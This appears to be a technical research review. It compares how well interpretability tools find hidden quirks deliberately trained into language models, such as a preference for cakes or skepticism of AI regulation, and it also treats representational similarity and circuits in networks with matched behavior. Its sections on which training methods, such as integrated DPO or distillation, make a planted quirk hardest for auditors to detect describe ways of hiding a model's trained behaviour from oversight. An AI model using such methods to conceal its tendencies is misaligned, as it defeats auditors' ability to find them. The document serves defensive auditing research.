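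The tools helped much more in some cases than they did on average. One document-trained model is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when specific laws come up. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 interviews without extra tools, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

Comparing the same models with and without a tool cancels any fixed advantage that a strong behavior gives the investigator. But a stronger behavior may also give the tool more to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues measured strength as the share of 50 test scenarios in which a model clearly showed its behavior, but they did not equalize strength across models.

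Even if the models had been matched on chat behavior, the document-trained models' quirks would probably still have been easier to find. The most successful tool overall had the models continue raw text, without looking at their internals. It found the quirk in 86.6% of attempts on the document-trained models with SFT, compared with 58.0% across all models. Continuing a document is close to what these models did in training, and a quirk rate measured on chat prompts doesn't show how often the quirk appears when they do it.

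### Large differences at matched rates

Szablewski and colleagues matched the rates approximately, as described earlier, and still found large differences. The table gives their logit lens results for the OLMo variants. Each score is the average probability of quirk-related words in the activation difference at the best of three layers.

| Variant | Cakes: quirk rate | Cakes: lens score | Italian food: quirk rate | Italian food: lens score | Submarines: quirk rate | Submarines: lens score |
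|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Mixed DPO | 29.7% | 0.03% | 12.9% | 1.9% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Unmixed DPO | 28.5% | 0.07% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Mixed transcripts | 29.0% | 0.01% | 9.2% | 0.10% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Unmixed transcripts | 30.6% | 0.04% | 11.3% | 0.09% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Mixed documents | 24.4% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 0.12% | excluded | excluded |
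| Unmixed documents | 23.4% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0.04% | excluded | excluded |

The remaining gaps in quirk rate can't explain the largest differences in score, because the variants with higher scores show the quirk less often. The integrated submarine variant shows the quirk most often and has the lowest score. The variant trained on unmixed transcripts has a rate 5 points lower and a score 20 times as high. Similarly, the document-trained cake variants have the lowest quirk rates and the highest scores.

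Which training method is the most readable depends on the quirk. Training on documents scores highest for cakes, DPO for Italian food, and training on transcripts for submarines. The order among the lowest scores means little, because many logit lens scores in the suite are below the noise floor.

The ranking also depends on the base model. For the Italian food quirk, activation oracles and steering rank the training methods similarly in OLMo and Gemma, but the rankings for cakes differ substantially. Results also depend on the layer, since steering reveals the Italian food quirk best at OLMo's middle layer and the submarine quirk best at later ones.

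Results depend even more on whether a tool reads a variant's own activations or their difference from a reference model's. Activation oracles did about equally well on all the Italian food variants when they read the variants' own activations, but their success varied widely when they read the differences. The logit lens scored below 0.1% on every quirk when applied to the variants' own activations, so an auditor without a reference model would have learned almost nothing from it. Wang and colleagues also used the variants' own activations when they found that the lens works better on more capable variants, so that correlation may rest on very small differences between scores.

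AuditBench found that document-trained models are easiest to audit, but this doesn't hold for the Italian food variants, at least with the logit lens. The difference may come from the documents. AuditBench's documents describe the model being trained and its behavior, while the Italian food documents are texts such as news articles and advertisements that convey the preference indirectly.

### Integrated training and distillation

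The integrated DPO variants come closest to a consistent result. With activation oracles and steering, they scored roughly lowest or second-lowest for every quirk and on both base models. The oracles identified the quirks in these variants 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for all directly trained variants.

Szablewski and colleagues mention one exception, the Italian food variant's high score with the logit lens, but it is a weak one. The 2.4% in the table comes from layer 7, where they describe the Italian food scores in their appendix as no higher than noise. At layer 14, the integrated variant scored 0.3% and the mixed DPO variant 1.9%.

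Integrated training differs from post-hoc DPO in two ways that might hide a quirk. It mixes in roughly 40 to 80 unrelated examples for each quirk example, and it teaches the quirk alongside everything else instead of at the end. The suite can't separate the effects of these two differences. Running the same DPO stage with all the quirk examples at the end would show how much the order matters.

Distilled students were harder still to read. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time on average across the 75 students of trained teachers in the main analysis. The average was lower than for directly trained variants with every quirk and both base models, by between 5.3 and 55.0 percentage points. The teacher's training made a large difference:

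| How the teacher learned the quirk | Students | Average oracle success |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 12 | 4.8% |
| Post-hoc DPO | 24 | 6.0% |
| Documents | 15 | 21.7% |
| Transcripts | 24 | 28.9% |

The students of all the DPO teachers average 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend making hard test cases by distilling from a post-hoc DPO teacher, which doesn't require rerunning a developer's whole DPO stage.

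All of these students learned through SFT on transcripts, the same algorithm that produced the transcript variants. So SFT doesn't always leave a readable quirk, and the training text must matter. The students didn't get less training, either. Every OLMo cake student trained on unmixed data had a larger dose (examples multiplied by learning rate) than the variant trained on unmixed cake transcripts. The submarine students showed the quirk a few points less often than their teachers, but that gap is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

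Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the quirk data for post-hoc training has an unnatural style, and that tools partly detect this style. A student is trained on its teacher's answers instead of that data, and those answers show the quirk in the teacher's usual style. This could also explain why it matters how the teacher was trained, since a transcript-trained teacher has picked up more of the style of its training texts than a DPO teacher and may pass some of it on.

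The students of prompted teachers are a problem for this explanation. A prompted teacher only follows an instruction and hasn't learned anyone else's style, yet activation oracles did particularly well on its students. But some of these students also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts, and some revealed it in ordinary output, so their quirks may have been easier to detect for other reasons. The students' training answers also show the quirk only about as often as the teacher does, whereas those of transcript variants show it every time. Training a student only on the answers that show the quirk would help separate the effect of this difference from that of style.

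### Whether mixing in unrelated data hides a quirk

Researchers disagree about whether adding unrelated training data makes a quirk harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that it does. The researchers trained three small models on 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web pages. Even 4,000 pages made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000 pages, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the quirk.

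The Lottery suite has eight pairs of OLMo variants that differ in whether half of their training data is unrelated. Adding the unrelated data substantially lowered the activation oracles' success in two pairs, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The results for students are also inconsistent. When students also trained on their teachers' answers to unrelated prompts, oracle success fell by an average of 17.4 percentage points for students of transcript-trained teachers, rose by 9.8 for students of document-trained teachers and barely changed for students of DPO teachers. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, partly because it can damage the model's general abilities.

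Matching quirk rates could explain the conflict. If a researcher adds web pages to the training data but keeps the number of quirk documents the same, the model may learn the quirk less well, which may leave a weaker trace. In the Lottery suite, the team would have corrected for this by adjusting the training until the quirk was as strong as before, which might also restore the trace.

The earlier study's measurements support this for one of its three models. The researchers scored how firmly each model held the false fact by averaging three tests: choosing between a true and a false answer, answering an open question, and judging which of two descriptions of the world is more likely. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with only 4,000 added pages, but the belief also weakened. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the belief weakened much less while the traces still shrank, so a weaker quirk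 is probably not the whole explanation. The tests can't rule that out, though, because they don't measure a quirk rate. A model may choose the false answer when asked and still bring up the false fact less often on its own.

The amounts of quirk data in the Lottery suite are evidence against the explanation. If mixing regularly weakened the quirk, the mixed variants should have needed more quirk examples than the unmixed ones to reach the same rate. They were trained on more in four of the eight pairs and fewer in the other four. For the cake quirk, the mixed DPO variant was trained on about 6,750 quirk examples and the unmixed one on 2,688, but the mixed document variant was trained on 720 documents about cakes and the unmixed one on 960. These counts are only a rough guide, since two of the pairs also differ in learning rate.

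Only two of the eight Lottery pairs mix documents with web pages, as the earlier study did. The other six mix chat data into DPO or transcript training. One of the two document pairs, the cake variants, had nearly equal quirk rates, and mixing did not reduce the trace there in Wang and colleagues' measurements on web text.

This pair also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve matching. Each variant was trained on fewer than 1,000 quirk documents rather than 40,000. If the trace comes from overfitting to a large, uniform dataset, a short training run may produce less of the kind of trace that mixing removes. The earlier study did find weaker traces with fewer documents, although the belief also weakened.

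Repeating the earlier experiment with a measured quirk rate would help settle the question. At each ratio of web pages to documents, the researcher would train one model with the original 40,000 documents and another with enough documents to restore the original quirk rate. If the trace returned along with the rate, matching would explain the conflict. The integrated variants are hard to read at matched rates and contain far more unrelated data than any of the mixed ones, which suggests also trying ratios well beyond two pages per document.

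### Repeating the training with reshuffled data

When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake variants on reshuffled data, the tools' scores barely changed for almost all the variants, which suggests that the differences between single training runs were mostly not due to luck.

Two variants' quirk rates moved by 5 to 7 points between repeated runs, but the scores stayed fairly stable. A mismatch of about 5 points in quirk rate therefore probably doesn't affect the scores much, though this is weak evidence for variants whose scores are already near zero.

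The team had the resources to repeat the training only for cakes, the least readable quirk. The most striking differences are for submarines, where each method was run only once on each base model with the original data. A 20-fold difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but smaller differences between submarine variants might be.

### Explanations other than behavior

Because the quirk rates are equal, the differences must come from something else about the training. Matching the rates did not equalize the dose, the style of the training text or the general damage to the model.

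The cake variants don't fit the simplest dose explanation, that more training leaves a clearer trace. Documents involved the least training and gave the highest logit lens scores, while mixed DPO involved about ten times as much and scored near zero. Longer training may instead weaken the trace, because it also changes many things unrelated to the quirk and may shrink the quirk's share of the total change. The submarine variants are consistent with this, since for both DPO and transcripts the mixed variant was trained on more examples than the unmixed one and scored lower. But those pairs differed in both mixing and dose, so either could explain the lower scores.

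Wang and colleagues' measurements show that general damage varies between variants with similar quirk rates, which makes it harder to assess. Training on the mixed cake transcripts damaged chat quality most, and the resulting model has the lowest lens score for the cake quirk, but several undamaged cake variants score almost as low.

The training text clearly affects the results. When Szablewski and colleagues replaced the original submarine data with wholly synthetic data, the quirk was generally harder to find with the logit lens and steering, and the ranking of the training methods changed. Some of the apparent effect of the training method may therefore come from the text.

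However, the text can't be the only cause, because the post-hoc DPO and transcript variants of a quirk learned from largely the same responses but have different scores. Among the unmixed variants, the transcript model's lens score is about three times the DPO model's for submarines, but about a tenth of it for Italian food. A researcher could test the role of style directly by having OLMo rewrite the quirk responses in its own words, then retraining both variants on the rewritten responses to the same quirk rate.

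## Networks with equal accuracy or identical outputs

Models with the same quirk rate match only loosely in behavior. Smaller networks can be matched much more strictly. Some answer every item in a complete test correctly, and some pairs give identical outputs for every possible input, yet their internals can still differ.

### Identical outputs, different representations

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden representation h, then multiplies h by a matrix W₂ to get its output y:

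h = W₁x, y = W₂h

A two-layer linear network computes a hidden representation h = W₁x and an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation from h to Qh. The output stays the same for every input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the network copies its input, and Q = diag(3, 1), which triples the activity of the first hidden neuron.

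| Input | Hidden layer, original | Hidden layer, stretched | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the original network, the representation of the third input, (1, 1), has a cosine of 1/√2 = 0.71 with each of the other two. In the stretched network, its cosine is 3/√10 = 0.95 with (1, 0) and 1/√10 = 0.32 with the other input. Someone who saw only the stretched network might conclude that it represents (1, 1) as a variation on (1, 0). The linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.85.

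Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out every set of weights that solves a given task in such a network. The weights can vary even more than Q allows, because the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need. To show how much, they chose optimal weights that arrange the hidden representations of the training items in the shape of an elephant.

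They also changed the weights of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. These examples prove that very different internals can support the same behavior, but ordinary training would not produce such a picture.

### Constraints that leave only one pattern

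If Q is a rotation, all the cosines stay the same. The pattern of similarities is unique only if a constraint rules out the stretches, and Braun and colleagues prove that either of two constraints does.

One option is to require the smallest possible sum of squared weights. With Q = diag(q, 1), the first neuron's two weights are q and 1/q, and q² + 1/q² is smallest at q = 1, so stretching or shrinking the neuron increases the sum.

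The other is robustness to noise in the weights. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when the weights in W₂ are large. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, its expected cost grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. For the three inputs above, the results are:

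| Network | Cosines of (1, 1) with the other inputs | Sum of squared weights | Cost of weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 and 0.71 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Stretched | 0.95 and 0.32 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| Most robust to weight noise | 0.61 and 0.61 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

The original network has the smallest weights, but it isn't the most robust to noise. The squared components of the three inputs sum to 3 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and to 1 perpendicular to it, so a network can reduce the effect of noise by shrinking the diagonal direction in its hidden layer. Each constraint produces a unique pattern, but the patterns differ here. They are guaranteed to match only if the inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and equally large on average.

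Requiring robustness to input noise doesn't determine the pattern, because that robustness depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change. Requiring good performance on new data doesn't determine it either, so matching two networks on a second test set as well wouldn't make their hidden layers any more alike.

When Braun and colleagues randomly varied the weights of two networks while keeping the task solved, the correlation between the networks' similarity patterns fluctuated unpredictably unless a constraint fixed both patterns. How well one network's activations predicted the other's depended more on which constraints applied than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

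Ordinary training may also constrain representations. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using small random batches of examples, and this randomness favors some solutions over others. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyzes deep linear networks trained on noisy labels. Almost all the lowest-loss solutions have dissimilar representations, but under the paper's idealized description of SGD, any layer of one trained network has the same similarity pattern as any layer of another, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports the same result in linear networks trained on transformed images of digits.

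In the two-layer example, if all outputs have equally noisy labels, the quantity that SGD tends to reduce has the same form as the increase in loss caused by weight noise, so SGD would lead to cosines of 0.61. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favors cosines of 0.71, and Ziyin and Chuang list it among the factors that break the alignment. Two training recipes that differ only in weight decay could therefore produce the same outputs from differently arranged representations.

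Something similar happens in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) finds that networks trained to keep their weights small store a memory along a single direction, while those trained to keep their activity low spread it over many directions.

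Outside such analyzable cases, researchers usually have networks with equal scores rather than equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* includes a pair of image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the representations of trucks lie between those of automobiles and ships, and in the other, between those of automobiles and horses. But the two classifiers assign very different probabilities to the same images, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 1.1 (0 would mean identical probabilities). The pair therefore mainly shows that networks with nearly equal losses can have very different outputs. The paper's constructed pairs are stronger evidence that representations can differ even when outputs nearly match, since their divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001 while their representations stay just as dissimilar. In the paper's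 experiments with trained networks, wider networks had more similar representations.

### Equal accuracy with circuits of different sizes

Differences in geometry do not show whether two networks rely on different parts to do the same task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of parts that carries the information needed for a task.

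In the first experiment, 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden neurons, learned to read six bits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy on all 64 possible inputs, so their answers were identical.

To test a set of neurons, the researchers had a network read three bits and, in a separate run, three "donor" bits. They replaced the set's activations from the first run with those from the donor run, then had the network read three more bits. If the set carries the running count, the final answer should be correct for the donor bits instead of the original three. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, so they could compute each set's success rate exactly. The smallest set with a success rate above 90% had two neurons in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one.

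They then tested six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The parts here were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. One of the models is OpenAI's original, and the other five share a training recipe and differ only in their random seed.

| Model | Accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
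|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The original's best pair works less than half the time, while the best pair in each of the other five models works more than 90% of the time. OpenAI used a different training recipe and dataset for the original, so this difference doesn't isolate chance variation.

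The number of heads exaggerates the differences among the five seeds. Two of them pass the 90% threshold by less than a percentage point and would need three heads to reach 91%. In one seed, the number needed for 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed. The seeds also have much in common. Each has exactly one pair of heads that passes 90%, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. Researchers comparing circuits should report the success rate at each size, because a small change in that rate can change the count by a whole head.

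The same thing happens in newer instruction-following models. Three Qwen2.5 models recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but at the 90% threshold the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each need three.

Picking the best of many sets of heads on a small test selects partly for luck, as does picking a tool's best layer. He and colleagues considered a case in which the best set of a given size actually falls half a percentage point short of a threshold. Testing every set of that size on 100 prompts led, 38% of the time, to the false conclusion that at least one passed. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened 16% of the time.

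### What behavior cannot settle

He and colleagues also prove that no amount of behavioral testing can establish certain claims about how a network works. Suppose a claim is true of network A and false of network B, and both give the same distribution of results in every experiment a researcher can run. She wants a rule for when to announce the claim, with at most a 5% chance of announcing it falsely, whichever network she has. Under such a rule, she would announce it at most 5% of the time when testing B. She would announce it equally rarely when testing A, where it is true, because A's results have the same distribution. More trials don't help, because their results are also distributed identically for both networks.

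The example concerns integrated information, which comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how much a system depends on the connections between its parts. Network A is a recurrent network of four units. Each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, and is correct with probability 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the unit. Network B is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with probability of about 0.697. A has 0.28 bits of integrated information and B has none.

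The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two steps later. In A, the starting state of every other unit enters the calculation twice and cancels out, which leaves the input plus noise. If a unit is right with probability p, the part of the signal that gets through it is 2p − 1, so for the four units of A together it is

0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155

The signal in B passes through two copying steps, which reduce it to 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155. The output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155) / 2 = 57.8% in both networks, whatever the other units' starting states, so no number of these trials can distinguish A from B.

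When an experiment does provide information, the theory gives a minimum cost. If D is the information per trial that separates the true network from the nearest one for which the claim is false, and α is the permitted error rate, then a rule that is sure to announce a true claim eventually needs at least

ln(1/α) / D

trials on average. As D approaches zero, this number grows without limit. Looking inside makes D positive in the example. Recording a single interior unit is enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about 4.

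Recording only part of a network's internals can fail to distinguish different networks, just as observing behavior can. If one unit of a four-unit network is never recorded, networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings after one step.

A and B match only at a delay of two steps, so their outputs after one or three steps would distinguish them. The linear networks are a stronger case because their outputs agree on every input. In the stretched network, the hidden representation of (1, 1) is closer to that of (1, 0) than to that of (0, 1). This is not true of the original network, so inputs and outputs alone cannot establish whether it is true of a given network.

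The proof concerns guarantees that hold for any network. In practice, a researcher who knows how a network was trained may have good reason to expect one mechanism over another. But that expectation has to come from earlier studies of the internals of similar networks, because behavior alone can't justify it.

### Reversing the order of training tasks

In Mutlu's experiment, introduced at the start, ordinary training produces the match. The two networks in a pair start from the same weights. One trains on the digits 0–4 for ten passes through the data and then on 5–9 for ten more, while the other trains on the two halves in the opposite order. Both then receive the same batches of all ten digits for up to 10,000 updates. Mutlu compares each pair at the first checkpoint that meets the matching criterion, which allows an accuracy gap of 0.2 percentage points.

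In the 16 of 20 pairs that matched on accuracy, the gap in representations (1 minus CKA) averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. More training didn't remove the gap. In a separate set of five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, the average gap rose from 0.153 to 0.190, though five pairs are too few to show that it grows with training. The gap also doesn't depend on the two tasks using separate sets of digits. When the tasks were upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, all five pairs matched on accuracy and the average gap was 0.162.

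Mutlu also trained linear probes to read the digit from one layer of each network. With 25 labeled images per digit, the probes were 1.0 percentage point more accurate on the networks that had learned 0–4 first. With 500 images per digit, the difference was 0.09 points, and an equivalence test found it to be within ±0.5 points.

Probes can be about equally accurate on two representations that aren't similar. In the linear example, a probe with weights v on the original hidden layer gives the same answers as one with weights vQ⁻¹ on the stretched layer, so with enough data the best probe does equally well on both. With few examples, how the information is arranged can affect how quickly a probe learns to extract it.

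The networks match less closely in their behavior than the 0.2-point criterion suggests. After 10,000 updates, when Mutlu ran the probes, the accuracy gap averaged 0.252 points over all 20 pairs. This average includes the four pairs that never matched, but picking the first checkpoint that passes also favors pairs that are close by chance. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between two such networks is about 0.17 points, nearly as large as the tolerance.

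The networks also make different mistakes. Their accuracies after 10,000 updates average 98.60% and 98.48%, so if their errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on

0.0140 × 0.9848 + 0.0152 × 0.9860 = 2.88%

of images. The observed disagreement is 2.74%. Two networks that found the same images hard would disagree much less. If they followed the usual pattern of disagreeing about as often as they err, the figure would be around 1.5%. Some of the difference in representations may therefore go with a difference in behavior that accuracy doesn't capture.

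Mutlu also doesn't report a noise floor, which would be the gap between two networks that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images in a different order. If that gap were also about 0.14, the order of the tasks would have no special effect. Without knowing that gap, nobody can attribute the 0.139 to the networks' training history.

One of Mutlu's follow-up experiments shows why researchers match behavior before comparing representations. Most of the networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. When Mutlu replaced these with units that let a little of the negative signal through, the average gap in representations after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115. Mutlu takes this as a clue that ReLU units help preserve traces of earlier training. But the average accuracy gap also fell, from 0.58 points to 0.13, so the representations may be closer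 only because the networks behave more alike.

### One picture drawn in two ways

Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks give the same output for every input they receive. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's entire behavior. The team converted the first, an evolved network, into an ordinary layered one without changing what it computes. They trained the second, which has the same architecture, with SGD from random weights.

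In the evolved network, neuron activity is symmetrical across the two halves of the picture from an early layer onward, while in the SGD network it doesn't become symmetrical until the output layer. Different neurons in the evolved network also correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth.

The difference also appears when Kumar and colleagues vary one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that have no recognizable meaning. To check for hidden order in the SGD network, the researchers also looked at its activity along other axes and moved its weights in random directions, but they found the same disorder.

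Since the pictures are effectively identical, behavior can't account for the difference. But the networks' training differed in many ways. People bred the evolved network through a long series of pictures, choosing the ones they found interesting, and probably favored variations that kept a picture recognizable. The SGD network was trained to copy just one picture. The experiment can't separate the effect of evolution from the effects of human selection or of the many earlier pictures.

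Kumar and colleagues worry that large language models may resemble the SGD skull, performing well despite disorganized internals that make it harder to generalize, create and keep learning. The weight sweeps support part of this for the skull, since small changes to the evolved network yield new, plausible skulls, but the comparison to language models remains an analogy.

### When the difference matters

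Two networks with identical outputs are interchangeable if nobody will alter them or use their activations. Their internals matter when someone adds noise, steers them, trains them further or reuses their representations for another task.

The linear networks show the first three effects. Weight noise adds 3.5 times as much error to the stretched network as to the original. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden layer, as activation steering might, raises the first output by 1 in the original but by only 1/3 in the stretched network. A tool that steers by a fixed amount would therefore score them differently.

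Training both networks further on the same example also makes their outputs differ. Suppose each gets one SGD update, with a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss, to move its first output for (1, 0) from 1 toward 2. In the original network, both weights of the first neuron go from 1 to 1.01, and the output becomes 1.02. In the stretched network, these weights go from 3 to 3.003 and from 0.333 to 0.363, and the output becomes 1.09.

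The evidence on reusing representations comes from early work on language models. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. They had written the grammar that generated the text, so they knew the lowest possible loss was 3.196. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify hidden grammatical symbols from each model's representations.

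| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to impair transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same architecture and almost the same loss, but the normally trained one does about 7 points better on both tasks. The third, which isn't a trained network, uses the correct probabilities for the missing word as its representation. It therefore has a perfect loss, but it does worst on both tasks.

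A deliberately impaired model shows only that such differences are possible, but ordinary choices of training length and model size also produced them. Models kept improving on the other tasks after their loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better on them than smaller models with almost the same loss.

Liu and colleagues link these differences to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights move a short way in a random direction. They measure it by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. For small random noise of variance σ² in the weights, the expected rise in loss is approximately

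(σ² / 2) × trace

so a flat solution is one that is robust to weight noise, as in the linear network. The trace was 8.0 for a normally trained model and 19.3 for one trained to transfer badly, which means that the same noise would do 2.4 times as much damage to the second. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that once SGD has reached the lowest possible loss it drifts toward flatter solutions.

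These results come mostly from artificial text, where a model can get very close to the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues note that getting that close on real large-scale data took too much compute. Two models trained on real data to equal loss may therefore differ in what they predict, and a difference in how well they transfer could come from their predictions as well as their internals.

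## Fine-tuning methods compared at similar task scores or refusal rates

Researchers can test a small network on every possible input, but can only sample a language model's behavior. Studies that compare the internals of models trained with SFT, DPO and RL often start from models with "similar" performance, but in some studies the scores are nearly 9 points apart, and others omit the exact scores.

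### Forgetting at equal accuracy

*RL's Razor* found that models forget less under RL than under SFT at equal accuracy on a new task. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct many times with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate. They then fitted a curve to the runs within 2 points of each method's best trade-off between new and old tasks. Picking the best of many noisy runs favors the method with more runs. SFT probably had more, since the listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, so this bias is unlikely to explain RL's advantage.

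In an appendix, the researchers compared representations by running random Wikipedia paragraphs through the base model and through SFT and RL models with similar accuracy on the new task. They used a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of paragraphs that are close neighbors in both models. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. The appendix doesn't specify how close the accuracies had to be or give a noise floor, but a small difference in accuracy probably wouldn't produce such a large gap in similarity.

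The training text differed too. The RL models learned from their own answers, while the SFT models learned from answers by GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1. This difference seems to matter most for forgetting. A simplified form of RL that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like full RL, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, behaved like SFT when trained on other models' right and wrong answers. The researchers didn't compare representations for these two methods, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.56 may come from the source of the text.

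They also traced one apparent difference in internals to rounding. Earlier work had reported that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. In their experiments, they saw this only when training in a low-precision number format, where very small updates are lost to rounding. With higher precision, the models performed equally well and the changes were no longer sparse.

### Circuits after SFT and RL

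In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL causes less forgetting because it leaves more of the base model's circuit intact. They trained the same Qwen model on science questions and looked for the attention heads that matter for answering chemistry questions.

Their search uses interchange interventions between questions that differ in one respect, such as the molecule. A mask for each head sets how much of that head's activation comes from the other question. The search adjusts the masks to make the other question's answer more probable while keeping the sum of the masks small, and gradually pushes each mask toward 0 or 1. The heads with a mask near 1 form the circuit.

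After two passes through the training data, the SFT model's circuit contained 59.0% of the heads in the base model's circuit, and the RL model's contained 72.5%. The RL model also kept more of its old abilities, although its outputs had moved further from the base model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that changes in circuits may therefore track forgetting better than changes in outputs. This doesn't conflict with *RL's Razor*, which predicts forgetting from the change in outputs on the new task, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured that change on the old tasks.

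Some of the overlap between circuits is due to chance, because each circuit contains about half of the model's 576 heads. In a separate count, the SFT model's circuit has about 265 heads and includes 52% of the base circuit, while the RL model's has 296 heads and includes 68%. Random sets of those sizes would include 46% and 51% of the base circuit on average, so circuit size accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point gap between the methods. The paper doesn't report how much the circuits found by two searches on the same model would overlap.

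The models are only loosely matched in accuracy. Rojas Nunez and colleagues sort them into three bands by their score on the new task: under 50%, 50% to 65%, and over 65%. The overlaps of 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL come from the top band, where one model could score 66% and another 85%. They don't give exact scores, but they mention that RL made smaller gains. Since the SFT models' overlap with the base circuit falls as their scores rise, a higher score could explain part of SFT's lower overlap. A 10-point difference in score would explain the whole 13.5-point gap if overlap fell by 1.35 points for each point of accuracy.

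According to the method section, the two models also had different starting points, because RL continued from the SFT model. But the chart of circuit overlap starts both methods at 100%. If RL did start from the SFT model, it began with a circuit that SFT had already changed, and must have restored heads rather than preserved them. The extra training might also explain why the RL model's outputs had moved further. In experiments described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the effect of RL depended on the starting point. After SFT, RL mostly concentrated probability on answers the model already favored. When applied directly to pretraining checkpoints, RL could also raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right.

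A closely matched comparison would start both methods from the base model and train several runs of each. Researchers would save checkpoints and pair those with equal accuracy on new questions. Matching accuracy to within 3 points takes thousands of questions. Studying RL after SFT would also require a control model that receives more SFT instead of RL. The experiments should cover other models, since Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied only one.

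### Features after SFT and RL

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* trained each of two Qwen models separately with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on the same 47,000 math problems. SFT used worked solutions by a larger model, and RL rewarded correct final answers. Crosscoders found many features almost exclusive to the SFT models and few specific to the RL models. The study attributes RL's better results on other subjects to RL introducing few new features.

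| Original model | Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
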